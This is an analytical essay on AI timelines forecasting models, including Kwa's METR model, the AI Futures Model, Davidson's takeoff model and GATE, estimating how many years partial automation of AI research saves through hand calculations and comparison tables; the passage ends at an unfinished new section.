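*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduces the idea with a simpler model, which assumes that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The dates in the table were calculated by hand for different values of these inputs, counting from mid-August 2026.

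| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Resulting AC date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |

The third row uses what Kokotajlo considers a lower bound for present uplift, and the last uses figures he derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees. The dates span three years, compared with the two decades Kwa got from the time-horizon factor. The range is narrower partly because the forecasters have a clearer idea of what uplift an AC would produce than of what task length it would need. It still depends on the doubling time, which here is estimated from a few months of survey answers from people who may overestimate their own gains.

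This simple model has no way to switch off the feedback from AI's contribution to research. If AI has already sped up the research that made later systems more useful, past growth in uplift includes that effect, and extending the trend assumes that it continues. The full model separates the feedback from the trend. The forecaster enters today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates the effective compute at which AI could replace the coding staff. It then simulates AI-assisted research until effective compute reaches that level.

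A higher estimate of present uplift therefore changes the forecast in two ways. It brings the AC requirement closer, which means the run without feedback would also reach it earlier, and it increases how much AI helps with research. Only the second effect adds to the years saved, so an earlier date in this version is weak evidence of stronger feedback.

The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster chooses the revenue a company would have when it first builds an AC, and the model converts that revenue to a capability level. In this method, R&D feedback can speed up revenue growth by speeding up capability growth. The method accounts for other influences on revenue, such as how much computation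 a company devotes to serving customers, only through the settings the forecaster chooses.

### The forecasts through 2026

The forecasters adjust the model's results for things it omits, and their final dates can differ from the model's by more than the time that partial automation takes off the wait. In December, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for AC. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median of 2029 but widened the range on both sides.

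AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The December post had put Lifland's at mid-2032.) These medians are the forecasters' own views. They moved mostly because newly tested systems had continued the fast trend in task length and METR's revised set of tasks showed faster growth. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

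Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he required for AC from 3 years to 1, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly 6 months at his new rate. The dates moved by about a year and a half, though none of the main reasons for the update was a change in how much AI helps with research.

The August update shows its new medians in charts and describes the forecasts as slightly shorter than April's. With Kokotajlo's settings, the three methods gave nearly the same answer. He moved the combined result one month earlier because events had been moving at about 75% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and that pace would mean AC in mid-2027. Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered his own forecasts to 60% and 80%.

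The August forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from government, for example. The forecasters had previously been unclear about this, and some had assumed it while others had not thought much about it. Part of any difference from the December and April dates could therefore come from the new assumption. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, also changed the online model's default settings from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's, which give earlier dates, so readers who try the model may want to check whose settings are loaded.

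The AI Futures Project updated its August dates on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The full title includes a forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027, meaning the rapid acceleration that could follow once AI does AI research by itself.

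## METR's simplified model, February 2026

Six weeks after the AI Futures Model came out, METR (2026) published a simplified version of it by Thomas Kwa, with 8 parameters rather than 33. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it. He left out time horizons and used rough estimates of uplift instead, an approach the AI Futures Project partly adopted in August. His median forecast for when AI will do 99% of AI R&D is 2032.

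Kwa did not publish a run without feedback, but the model is simple enough to solve by hand. With inputs from the middle of his ranges, freezing automation at its January 2026 level delays the 99% date by about nine months.

### Two equations

The first equation gives the rate at which software improves, and the second gives the share of research tasks that AI can do:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

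f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_hac))

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's input |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Computation | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; growth then falls from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |
| f | Share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do | 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026 |
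| α, ζ | How strongly research responds to labour and to computation | Sum of 0.8 to 1 |
| α/(α + ζ) | Labour share of research | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| β | How quickly further improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| 1/v | How much more effective compute each step of automation takes | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| E_hac | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |

The term L/(1−f) is human labour, L, multiplied by METR's uplift formula, 1/(1−f). Kwa assumes that AI always keeps up on the tasks it does, so only the human tasks limit the pace.

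σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. To go from doing half the tasks to doing 73% of them, AI needs effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/v), which is 17 at the middle of Kwa's range, where 1/v is 2.85. Once AI does most of the tasks, each further tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the share left to people by a factor of about 2.2.

Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking colleagues. The program draws each one from a triangular distribution over its range. He gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in his summary and as mid-2032 further down. In most simulations, AI research produces 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035 as it does today.

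### Freezing automation by hand

The following estimate is a hand calculation, not a METR result. It uses f = 0.375, 1/v = 2.85, α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69 and β = 0.65, and sets S, L and C to 1 in January 2026. In the frozen run, f stays at 0.375 in the labour term, so AI multiplies human labour by a constant 1.6. Both runs end when effective compute reaches the level at which AI could do 99% of the tasks.

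That level comes from the second equation. The log-odds of f, log(f/(1−f)), are −0.51 at 37.5% and 4.60 at 99%. Multiplying the difference, 5.11, by 2.85 gives 14.55, the natural logarithm of the growth required. Effective compute must therefore grow about 2.1 million-fold, or 6.32 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

With f frozen, the first equation has an exact solution:

S^β = 1 + β × log 5 × ∫ L^α C^ζ dt

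The log 5 sets software growth to fivefold a year at the start. When the feedback is on, the quantity inside the integral is also multiplied by (0.625/(1−f))^α, the effect of automation since January 2026. That factor depends on S, so the calculation runs in half-year steps. Kwa doesn't give a growth rate for computation during 2029, so the calculation assumes twofold growth.

| Start of year | Tasks AI can do, with feedback | Boost to research from new automation | Growth in effective compute, with feedback | Growth in effective compute, f frozen |
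|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 59% | 1.1 times | 1.08 OOMs | 1.06 OOMs |
| 2029 | 89% | 1.4 times | 3.16 OOMs | 3.02 OOMs |
| 2031 | 97% | 1.9 times | 4.81 OOMs | 4.51 OOMs |
| 2033 | Just under 99% | 2.4 times | 6.26 OOMs | 5.82 OOMs |

The run with feedback reaches 6.32 OOMs in February 2033, and the frozen run does so in October 2033. If computation keeps growing 2.6-fold through 2029, both dates come about four months earlier and the gap between them is nearly the same.

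Removing AI's help altogether, including the 1.6-fold boost people had in January 2026, delays the date only to December 2033. Compared with that date, AI's help saves ten months instead of nine.

The time saved depends more on the end point than on the baseline. The run with feedback reaches 90% automation in early 2029, a saving of only about two months. Getting from 90% to 99% takes almost four more years and accounts for most of the time saved.

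### Why the saving is small

By February 2033, automation has multiplied human labour on the remaining tasks by more than 60 since the start of 2026. Labour is raised to the power α, so this multiplies research output by 2.4. Computation has grown about 280-fold in the same period and has an exponent of 0.69, so it multiplies output by 49. Growth in human staff contributes another factor of 1.7. Research output therefore rises about 200-fold, and most of the rise would have happened without any new automation.

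Diminishing returns then reduce what the extra research achieves. At the start of 2033, software efficiency is growing 2.6-fold a year in the run with feedback and 2.2-fold a year in the frozen run. By then, the additional automation since 2026 has made software 2.8 times as efficient as in the frozen run. Effective compute in the frozen run is growing about fourfold a year, so the frozen run reaches the same level roughly nine months later.

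Computation also counts directly towards effective compute, whatever happens in research. One commenter on the note switched off software progress and still got 99% automation by 2045. With the mid-range inputs used here, computation alone produces 99% automation in about 2050. Software progress therefore brings the date forward by about 17 years in this model, but most of that comes from running more experiments on more chips, and only a small part from AI's contribution to labour.

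The low weight on labour is a guess, though it has some outside support. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that overall AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.43. That exponent applies to speed, whereas Kwa's α applies to something more like headcount. Doubling the number of researchers helps less than doubling their speed. If effective labour grows with the square root of headcount, as it roughly does for coders in the AI Futures Model, the equivalent α is about 0.2. The comparison is loose because Redwood's figure covers all AI progress, while Kwa's covers only software.

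### What moves the date and what moves the saving

Kwa varied each input in turn and found that β and 1/v delay the 99% date the most, while the labour share has little effect on it. He explains that automation is increasing labour quickly and investment is increasing computation quickly, so it makes little difference which is weighted more heavily.

Repeating the hand calculation at the ends of Kwa's ranges shows that the labour share does matter for R&D feedback.

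| Input changed | Date with feedback | Date with f frozen | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | February 2033 | October 2033 | 9 |
| Labour share 0.12 | March 2033 | July 2033 | 4 |
| Labour share 0.35 | December 2032 | February 2034 | 14 |
| β = 0.3 | February 2030 | October 2030 | 8 |
| β = 1 | June 2035 | February 2036 | 8 |
| 1/v = 1.5 | December 2028 | May 2029 | 5 |
| 1/v = 4.2 | February 2038 | January 2039 | 11 |

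Raising the labour share from its lowest value to its highest moves the forecast by only three months but more than triples the saving. A higher labour share makes research depend less on computation, which slows the frozen run. In the run with feedback, automation offsets this slowdown.

Changing β, by contrast, moves the forecast by more than five years but leaves the saving almost unchanged. When β is high, automation produces a smaller lead in software, but everything else also progresses more slowly, so the lead takes about as long to close. A sensitivity analysis of forecast dates is therefore a poor guide to which inputs determine the years saved.

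Changing several inputs together could produce a saving outside the table's range. Within it, no single input brings the saving much above a year.

### Cautious assumptions, and one that isn't

Kwa chose some assumptions to make the forecast late rather than early. One is that AI never automates every task, whereas in the AI Futures Model the curve for coding would level off at 105% of tasks, so it passes 100% at an attainable level of effective compute. Another is that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for scarce work on the others. If Kwa had used the AI Futures Model's ρ of −2 with unlimited AI labour, automation between January 2026 and the 99% point would multiply research output by 3.7 instead of 2.4. Both assumptions weaken the feedback, so they delay the forecast date and reduce the years saved.

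METR's first published version of the note listed a third cautious assumption, that task length doesn't grow faster than exponentially. Kwa removed it from the list when he revised the note a day later, although the revised model still doesn't use time horizons. Growth in software efficiency slows over time under his settings, even as automation speeds up research.

He also doesn't model research taste. He treats its early stages as continuous with the planning that coding already involves, and ignores the later stages, so he sees the model as forecasting when AI can do the research, not how fast progress would be afterwards. Leaving taste out probably makes his estimate of the years saved too low, because his end point is 99% automation of all AI R&D, and most of the gain from taste in the AI Futures Model comes after coding is fully automated.

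Kwa's model omits the AI Futures Model's limit on what unlimited labour can achieve, which brings the date of full automation forward. It combines labour and computation with a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. According to Kwa, Lifland includes the limit because he finds infinite progress from one input alone implausible. Kwa replies that it isn't so implausible at the extreme, since an infinite workforce could do the calculations for training runs by hand. He also argues, more practically, that the ratio of labour to computation changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period in question, too little for the choice of formula to matter much.

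A commenter tested this by replacing the formula with one that allows bottlenecks, up to the extreme case in which the scarcer input alone determines research output. The date moved by perhaps two years. The commenter had expected a much larger effect, because economists usually treat the strength of such bottlenecks as a crucial parameter. Kwa thought the disagreement with economists was really about whether AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

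The test covered the date of full automation but not the years saved by partial automation, and the two could again respond differently. If computation is the scarcer input, extra AI labour adds nothing and the feedback disappears.

### Objections to the forecast

One of the AI Futures Model's developers welcomed a model based on uplift but found its results "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output, and said he hadn't worked out probabilities for it. He makes a stronger claim in the note itself, where he writes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or it hits a wall, for example because growth in staff and computation slows around 2030 and companies find nothing new worth spending on. His evidence is that neither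 a high β nor a high 1/v alone pushes the median past 2036, unless 1/v exceeds 3.6. This covers only uncertainty in the model's eight parameters, not the possibility that the logistic curve is the wrong shape or that training data runs short.

Kwa had also claimed that rough estimates of uplift give much narrower forecasts than time horizons do. The same developer doubted this because so little is known about present uplift or how it is changing. Kwa replied that if AI could do 37.5% of the work at the start of 2026 and at most 20% a year earlier, automation must be rising steeply. A continued rise at that rate would rule out the longest forecasts from the AI Futures Model.

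The argument also constrains Kwa's own inputs. A rise from 20% to 37.5% adds 0.88 to the log-odds. With effective compute growing about 13-fold a year, as his inputs imply, 1/v could be at most 2.9, which would rule out the slower half of his range. If the 2025 figure was 10% instead, 1/v would be 1.5, at the fast end. Nobody measured the figure that year, and judging by the last table, the difference between 10% and 20% shifts the forecast date by more than four years.

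The starting figure for uplift was no more certain. Kwa had taken a value of 1.6 from the AI Futures Project's website, but the developer replied that it was out of date and should have been 1.8. Kwa called his own range of 1.4 to 2.5 an educated guess, but he thought the idea that an AI needs a 125-year time horizon to automate coding was at least as much of a guess. The two eventually agreed that by the end of 2026, uplift could plausibly be the better basis for forecasts.

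Another commenter disputed that a narrower forecast is better, arguing that precise models tend to make people overconfident. Kwa replied that modellers shouldn't artificially widen a model's range to match their general uncertainty, and should instead collect data on uplift directly.

He proposed doing so with randomised trials, surveys of AI companies' staff, and transcripts of people working with coding agents. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried the transcript method a week later. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and in a check on 34 samples its estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of human estimates. An error of that size is larger than the range Kwa had assumed for uplift in January, although averaging over many tasks would reduce it if the errors fall in both directions.

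By July, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents were making Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his METR colleagues dispute this. In the February model with mid-range inputs, AI multiplies human labour by only 1.9 in mid-2026. If the July estimate is right and Anthropic is typical of the leading companies, automation is ahead of the model's mid-range path. That would bring the date forward in both runs, because effective compute would need to grow less before AI could do 99% of the work.

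## Which assumptions produce the spread

The table compares the five models. The wait starts in April 2025 for the AI 2027 timelines model and in January 2026 for Kwa's simplified model.

| Model | End point | What the comparison run switches off | Date with feedback | Date without feedback | Years saved | Share of the wait without feedback | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
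| Full Takeoff Model, best guess | AI could do all cognitive tasks | AI's work in software research, hardware research and the wider economy | 2044 | Unavailable | 6 to 8 | – | Date and six-year estimate published; upper end inferred from takeoff lengths |
| GATE, median settings | AI can do all economically useful tasks | No such run available | 2034 | Unavailable | Unavailable | – | Date published |
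| AI 2027 model, time horizons, superexponential | Superhuman Coder | AI's speed-up of algorithmic progress | January 2027 | September 2028 | 1.7 | 48% | Date with feedback published; the rest calculated by hand |
| AI 2027 model, time horizons, exponential | Superhuman Coder | As above | September 2028 | November 2031 | 3.2 | 48% | As above |
| AI 2027 model, benchmarks and gaps, titotal's rerun | Superhuman Coder | As above | December 2028 | About December 2032 | 4 | 52% | Date with feedback and delay published; the rest follows from them |
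| AI 2027 model, benchmarks and gaps, another reader's rerun | Superhuman Coder | As above | About the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 2.2 | 37% | Both dates published |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's December 2025 settings | Automated Coder | AI's help with coding and with choosing experiments | Late 2030 | Unavailable | About 0.5 | – | Date published; saving calculated by hand |
| Kwa's simplified model, mid-range inputs | AI can do 99% of AI R&D tasks | Automation beyond its January 2026 level | February 2033 | October 2033 | 0.75 | 10% | Calculated by hand |

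The figures for Kwa's model come from solving the equations in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The two benchmarks-and-gaps rows compare median dates, so they only approximate the median number of years saved.

For two more models, adding the saving to the published date gives a rough estimate of the share of the wait that automation removes. Davidson's 6 to 8 years would be 22% to 28% of a wait that began in 2023, and the half a year in the AI Futures Model would be about 9% of its wait. The models therefore differ in this share as well as in the number of years. The share is about half in most AI 2027 runs, a quarter in Davidson's model and a tenth in the two newest models.

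### What a constant uplift is worth

A simplified case shows how these differences arise. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by a constant factor m, while everything else grows steadily. Software efficiency S follows the standard research equation, written here as a growth rate, with R for research effort:

(dS/dt)/S = R^λ × S^(−β)

Without AI's help, R grows at a rate of n a year. (Growth rates here are continuous, so n is 0.69 for inputs that double every year.) Software can grow steadily only if R^λ and S^β grow equally fast, so S grows at a rate of λn/β.

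If AI multiplies research effort R by m, a programme without AI would take ln(m)/n years to reach the same effort through growth in staff and computation. If AI had always provided this boost, software would always be ln(m)/n years ahead. The exponents λ and β cancel out because stronger diminishing returns shrink the gap in software level and slow the programme closing it in the same proportion.

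ln(m)/n is an upper limit on the lead, because AI's help begins at a particular date and the lead builds up from zero. With λ at 1, n at 0.2 and research effort doubled, the limit is 3.5 years. Two years after the doubling, software is 1.4 years ahead of where it would have been. It is 2.4 years ahead after five years and 3.1 years ahead after ten.

Two more steps turn this into a limit on the years saved. Full automation depends on effective compute, which also grows because companies buy more and better chips. If software supplies a share s of that growth, a one-year lead in software is worth s years of overall progress. AI's help also acts only on the labour part of research. If labour has a weight of a in a Cobb-Douglas formula, an uplift of u in labour multiplies research effort by u^a. Together these give

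years saved ≤ s × a × ln(u) / n

The limit holds if growth is steady, labour and computation combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, and uplift never rises above u. Staff and computation must also follow the same path in both runs. If the comparison run freezes AI's help instead of removing it, u is measured relative to the frozen level.

Two invented cases show how far apart reasonable-looking inputs can put the limit:

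| | Software's share of growth (s) | Weight of labour (a) | Uplift (u) | Growth of research effort (n) | Limit on years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth, research limited by labour | 0.8 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | About 9 years |
| Fast growth, research limited by computation | 0.6 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.9 | About 2 months |
| Contribution to the difference | 1.3 times | 4 times | 2.1 times | 4.5 times | 50 times |

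Uplift matters less than the debate about it might suggest, because the limit depends on the logarithm of uplift. Raising uplift from 3 to 10 roughly doubles the limit. The weight of labour and the growth of research effort together account for a factor of 18 in the 50-fold spread.

In a model without diminishing returns, the time saved is proportional to the length of the wait. If software supplies half of all progress and AI permanently doubles the speed of software progress, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. A wait of 10 years then falls to 6.7 years, and a wait of 20 years falls to 13.3. With diminishing returns and n at 0.2, doubling research effort saves at most 1.7 years in either case.

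In the early 2030s in Kwa's model, software supplies about 57% of growth in effective compute, labour has a weight of 0.23, and research effort would grow at a rate of about 0.55 without new automation. Automation between January 2026 and the 99% point raises labour 62-fold. With these inputs, the formula gives a limit of one year, close to the simulated saving of nine months in the table.

### The length of the wait

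Speed-ups remove a fixed share of the wait in the AI 2027 model, unless staff or computation slow down along the way, so anyone who expects a longer wait also gets a larger saving. In the benchmarks-and-gaps version of the forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic, several people each estimated the time needed to close the gaps between passing a research benchmark and coding at an AI company. At the 2024 rate of progress, Jurkovic's central estimates add up to 33 months, Lifland's to 42.5, and those of two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch to 75. Applying Lifland's speed-ups to these totals saves 1.3, 1.7 and 3 years respectively. Forecasters who agree on how much AI helps can therefore still differ by a factor of more than two in the years it saves.

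Davidson's simulations show the same pattern. His report for Open Philanthropy includes a second set of runs in which the median training requirement is about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. In these runs, the median date for full automation is 2033 instead of 2043, and median takeoff is 1.7 years instead of 2.9. If automation makes takeoff 2.5 times as fast in both sets, as it does in his best-guess scenario, it removes about 4.4 years from takeoff in the first set and 2.6 in the second. The factor may not be exactly the same in both sets, but automation clearly saves less time in the second.

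Partial automation saves few years when the forecast wait is short, partly because it can't save more than the whole wait. The effective FLOP gap also can't be wider than the distance from today's largest training run to full automation, so the gap tends to be narrower when full automation is easier to reach. Companies can cross much of a narrow gap just by devoting more of the world's chips to one training run. In Davidson's simple calculation without automation, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) takes about 8 years to cross, while a gap of 2 OOMs takes two or three.

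If full automation came early, there would also be less computation for running AI researchers. Davidson writes that if training the system takes less than 10^28 FLOP, developers may be unable to run enough copies of it to speed up research much after full automation. The same shortage would limit weaker systems before full automation.

With diminishing returns, the saving no longer grows in proportion to the wait. A longer wait mainly lets the software lead get closer to its limit. The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model both work this way, so moving the date by ten years may change the saving by only a few months.

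### How early useful automation starts

The earlier AI starts helping, the more of the work left before full automation it can speed up. The models measure this stretch differently, but their estimates can be put on a similar scale. Davidson expects AI to need 4 OOMs of effective compute to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. In GATE, automation rises from 10% to 100% over about 6 OOMs. In Kwa's model, going from 20% to 99% of AI R&D tasks takes 7.4 OOMs with mid-range inputs, and between 3.9 and 10.9 across his range for the pace of automation. The tasks differ, since Kwa counts only those in AI research.

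Starting from January 2026 with automation frozen, effective compute in Kwa's model would take 9 or 10 years to grow by 7.4 orders of magnitude. The gap in Davidson's model is narrower, but crossing it without AI's help takes about as long, 8 to 12 years. AI therefore has a similar amount of time to be useful in both models, so this time can't explain why Davidson's saving is so much larger.

The saving also depends on when uplift rises within that stretch. Correcting a bug in the AI 2027 model changed only the timing of the rise, and it reduced the saving from 48% of the wait to 35%.

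Evidence about when automation starts has changed since 2023. Davidson resampled any inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 5% of research and development or 1% of the economy. That was reasonable at the time, and it lowered the median gap in his simulations from 4 OOMs to 3.3. METR assumed that 25% to 50% of AI R&D tasks had been automated by January 2026. In a model fitted to that starting point, some of the feedback from automation would already have happened.

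How much of the saving comes from AI's help before January 2026 depends on the logarithm of uplift. Kwa's mid-range inputs put uplift at 1.6 in January 2026 and 100 at the end, and the logarithm of 1.6 is about a tenth of the logarithm of 100. Removing AI's help altogether, instead of freezing it, therefore raises the saving from nine months to ten.

Capability might also jump. Davidson tentatively gives a 6% chance of a jump near human level that equals more than ten years of earlier progress. Partial automation would then have little time to speed up research, however strong the feedback loop might have been under steady progress.

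### Diminishing returns

The presence of diminishing returns greatly affects the number of years saved, but their exact strength may hardly affect it. Varying Kwa's exponent β from 0.3 to 1 moves his date for full automation by more than five years, yet the saving stays at about eight months because β cancels out in the derivation when growth is steady.

Strong diminishing returns reduce the share of the wait that automation removes. Eight months is 14% of the wait without feedback when β is 0.3, and 7% when β is 1. The steady-growth formula implies the same pattern, because a higher β lengthens the wait without changing the number of years saved. Faster growth in both computation and research effort would shorten both the wait and the saving, leaving the share unchanged.

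The AI 2027 model gives a larger saving relative to its wait than the newer models do, partly because it originally left out diminishing returns. But a model can include them and still give a large saving, as Davidson's does at six to eight years.

GATE doesn't fit the steady-growth case. It sets software growth at 70% a year in 2025, regardless of research spending. To sustain that pace, spending would have to grow at a continuous rate of 56% a year with the returns in Epoch's documentation, or 160% with the exponents in the paper. If spending grows more slowly, software progress slows, the cancellation fails, and the saving also depends on the strength of diminishing returns.

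By default, GATE caps software efficiency at 10,000 times the 2025 level, and the cap slows progress long before software reaches it. In *GATE*'s equations, once software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025, it improves at half the speed it would without the cap. The largest training run must grow by about 8.3 orders of magnitude to reach full automation, and software can supply at most 4 of those, or 48%. The rest has to come from money and hardware, even if AI makes software research very fast.

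### Bottlenecks and the labour share

The models differ in how much extra output a given amount of automation produces. When AI does a share x of tasks, labour output can rise by a factor of 1/(1 − x) in Kwa's model, up to 1/(1 − x)^1.5 in the AI Futures Model and up to 1/(1 − x)^3 in Davidson's. At 90% automation, these factors are 10, 32 and 1,000.

These differences affect the years saved less than their size suggests. Davidson's assumption can at most triple Kwa's limit on years saved, because the logarithm of 1,000 is three times the logarithm of 10, and it does so only with unlimited AI labour. When AI just keeps pace with people, all three models give the tenfold increase.

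The weight of labour then determines how much this increase speeds up research. Kwa uses a weight of 0.12 to 0.35. Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that AI able to match the best people on the research benchmark might raise researchers' productivity by 50%, which could speed up algorithmic progress by 15% after allowing for limited computation. Their example implies a weight of about 0.34.

The same weight makes Lifland's final multiplier of 8.5 look less extreme. That multiplier would require a roughly 500-fold increase in labour. Superhuman Coders are defined as 30 times as numerous as a company's engineers and 30 times as fast, which would increase coding labour alone 900-fold. This doesn't confirm the multiplier, because coding is only part of research and the calculation assumes that adding labour always helps. But it suggests that the AI 2027 model's large saving comes less from the final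 multiplier than from the high multipliers before it and the model's omission of diminishing returns.

Kwa's model, unlike the AI Futures Model, puts no upper limit on the gain from more coders, but in both models computation is scarcer when automation is fast. METR reports that each human or AI coder has much less computation than today in runs where automation arrives around 2030, and about the same amount as today in runs where it takes until 2035. A bottleneck in experiments would therefore weaken the feedback most in the runs with the earliest dates.

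Labour's weight affects the saving by changing both how much AI's uplift adds to research and how fast research effort would grow without AI. Kwa assumes that after 2029 human staff grow by 10% a year and computation roughly doubles, so putting more weight on labour slows growth in the run without AI. This helps explain why raising labour's weight by a factor of 2.9, from 0.12 to 0.35, multiplies the saving by 3.5.

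GATE has a different bottleneck, because research in the model depends on money. A user can tighten this bottleneck by assuming that displaced workers leave the labour force permanently instead of moving to other tasks. If AI does half of all tasks and capital is fixed, this assumption lowers the largest possible gain in output from 3.1 times to 2 times, by a hand calculation. The resulting speed-up in software falls from 17% to 10%. *GATE* describes the effect of this choice on economic growth as typically modest.

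### Growth in staff and computation

Automation saves more years when other inputs grow slowly, because without AI's help researchers would have to wait longer for more people and chips. Doubling research effort with AI saves at most one year of software progress if effort would have doubled in a year anyway, but can save five if that doubling would have taken five years.

The models make very different assumptions about this alternative:

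| Model and period | Growth rate of research effort without new automation (n) | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, hardware research after the investment surge | 0.17 | 4.1 years |
| Davidson, software research after the investment surge | 0.25 | 2.8 years |
| AI Futures Model, as implied by recent progress | About 0.6 | 14 months |
| Kwa, 2026 to 2028 | 0.89 | 9 months |
| Kwa, early 2030s | About 0.55 | 15 months |

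The AI Futures figure is a rough inference from Lifland's settings. It assumes that growth is steady and that half of it comes from software. Davidson's figures cover human labour in software research, and human labour and equipment in hardware research. They don't include computation for experiments, which the newer models count.

A tenfold boost to effort is worth at most nine years of software progress at Davidson's rate for software research, but 2.6 years at Kwa's rate for 2026 to 2028. Davidson did not assume an unusually slow industry by the standards of 2023. He based his rate for hardware research on past growth in hardware and other fields, including American defence and space research after the Second World War. AI companies have since grown much faster.

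In Kwa's model, the limit on the time saved depends heavily on how fast research effort grows and how much weight labour has in research. With his inputs, the limit is one year. If research effort grew at Davidson's 0.25 instead of 0.55, it would be 2.2 years. If research also depended only on labour, with a weight of 1 instead of 0.23, it would be 9.4 years. These figures hold software's share of progress and the final uplift fixed, which a full simulation would not.

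A slowdown during the wait also raises the saving, even if AI doesn't become more useful. In the exponential version of the AI 2027 model, a slowdown raises the saving from 3.2 years to about 6.

Investment in the largest training run also matters, although it isn't an input to research. Davidson expects the fraction of the world's chips used for that run to grow about threefold a year until it reaches a cap. Until then, rising spending accounts for much of the growth in effective compute, and software's share s is small. AI's help with software becomes more valuable once this rise in spending ends.

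### Software, hardware and economic growth

In the AI 2027 model, the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model, AI speeds up only software research. In Davidson's model, it also speeds up hardware research and growth in the wider economy. In GATE, AI affects software and hardware research only through their funding.

Hardware could contribute more than software in Davidson's model if it had enough time. With the returns he estimated, permanently doubling annual research spending would eventually make hardware 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) better, and software 0.4 OOMs better, than they would otherwise be. When effective compute grows by 0.4 OOMs a year, those gains are equal to nearly four years of progress from hardware and nearly one from software.

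However, hardware takes much longer than software to respond to extra spending. In a hand calculation that leaves out the penalty for parallel work, five years of doubled spending would put hardware about 0.5 OOMs ahead and software about 0.3. Hardware would have reached only a third of its eventual lead by then, and software more than three quarters.

Those figures also assume that better designs become working chips at once. Open Philanthropy's model includes a delay because companies sometimes have to upgrade or build factories first. Davidson thinks that if organisations are slow to adopt AI, full automation could arrive before earlier systems have had much effect on hardware. Hardware can therefore contribute much more to a twenty-year forecast than to a three-year one. Including AI's effect on hardware in the AI 2027 model would probably have changed its dates only slightly.

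Economic growth from AI can shorten the wait by increasing spending on chips. If the added spending doubles the available computation, it doubles effective compute directly and also lets researchers run more experiments. Models with a fixed schedule for computation leave out this effect. The omission matters less if investors would have supplied the money anyway because of what they expect AI to do later.

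Comparing models with different channels can make the feedback in one of them look stronger than it is. Davidson's six to eight years include all three channels. The closest comparison to the other models would be the number of years if AI helped only with software, but his published estimates don't give that number.

### When uplift rises near the end

The formula works best when uplift reaches a moderate level and stays there, and badly when uplift rises steeply just before full automation. Under the simplest formula, AI that does 99% of tasks multiplies labour by 100, and AI that does 99.9% multiplies it by 1,000. Using the larger number raises the limit on years saved by 50%, even though uplift may exceed 100 for only a few weeks.

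Davidson's toy model shows why a very high uplift late in the journey adds so little to the time saved. Uplift in the model is 1 divided by the share of the journey still to go, so it becomes infinite at the end, but automation saves only half of the total time. The last tenth of the journey accounts for 19% of that saving. Making that tenth instantaneous would add just 1% to the saving, because the journey is nearly over by then.

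A limit based on the final uplift is too high when uplift stays low for most of the wait, often by a large margin. With a share of 0.8 for software, a labour weight of 1 and research effort growing at 0.2, a final uplift of 100 gives a limit of 18 years. The real saving could be a small fraction of that if uplift stayed below 2 for most of the wait. Using the average uplift doesn't fix this, because help that comes early has more time to build up a lead.

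The formula can also give a limit that is too low if the user assumes present growth will continue. With the growth rates of early 2026, it gives about eight months for Kwa's model, while the full calculation gives nine. Growth in staff and computation slows before the end of the run, so each unit of software progress takes longer to recover.

If the loop from better software to additional AI labour is strong enough, the modeller can no longer set the growth rate of research effort in advance, because uplift at each date depends on how much earlier uplift has already improved the software. The modeller then has to simulate both runs, since the formula needs a value for u that only the simulation can supply.

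## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

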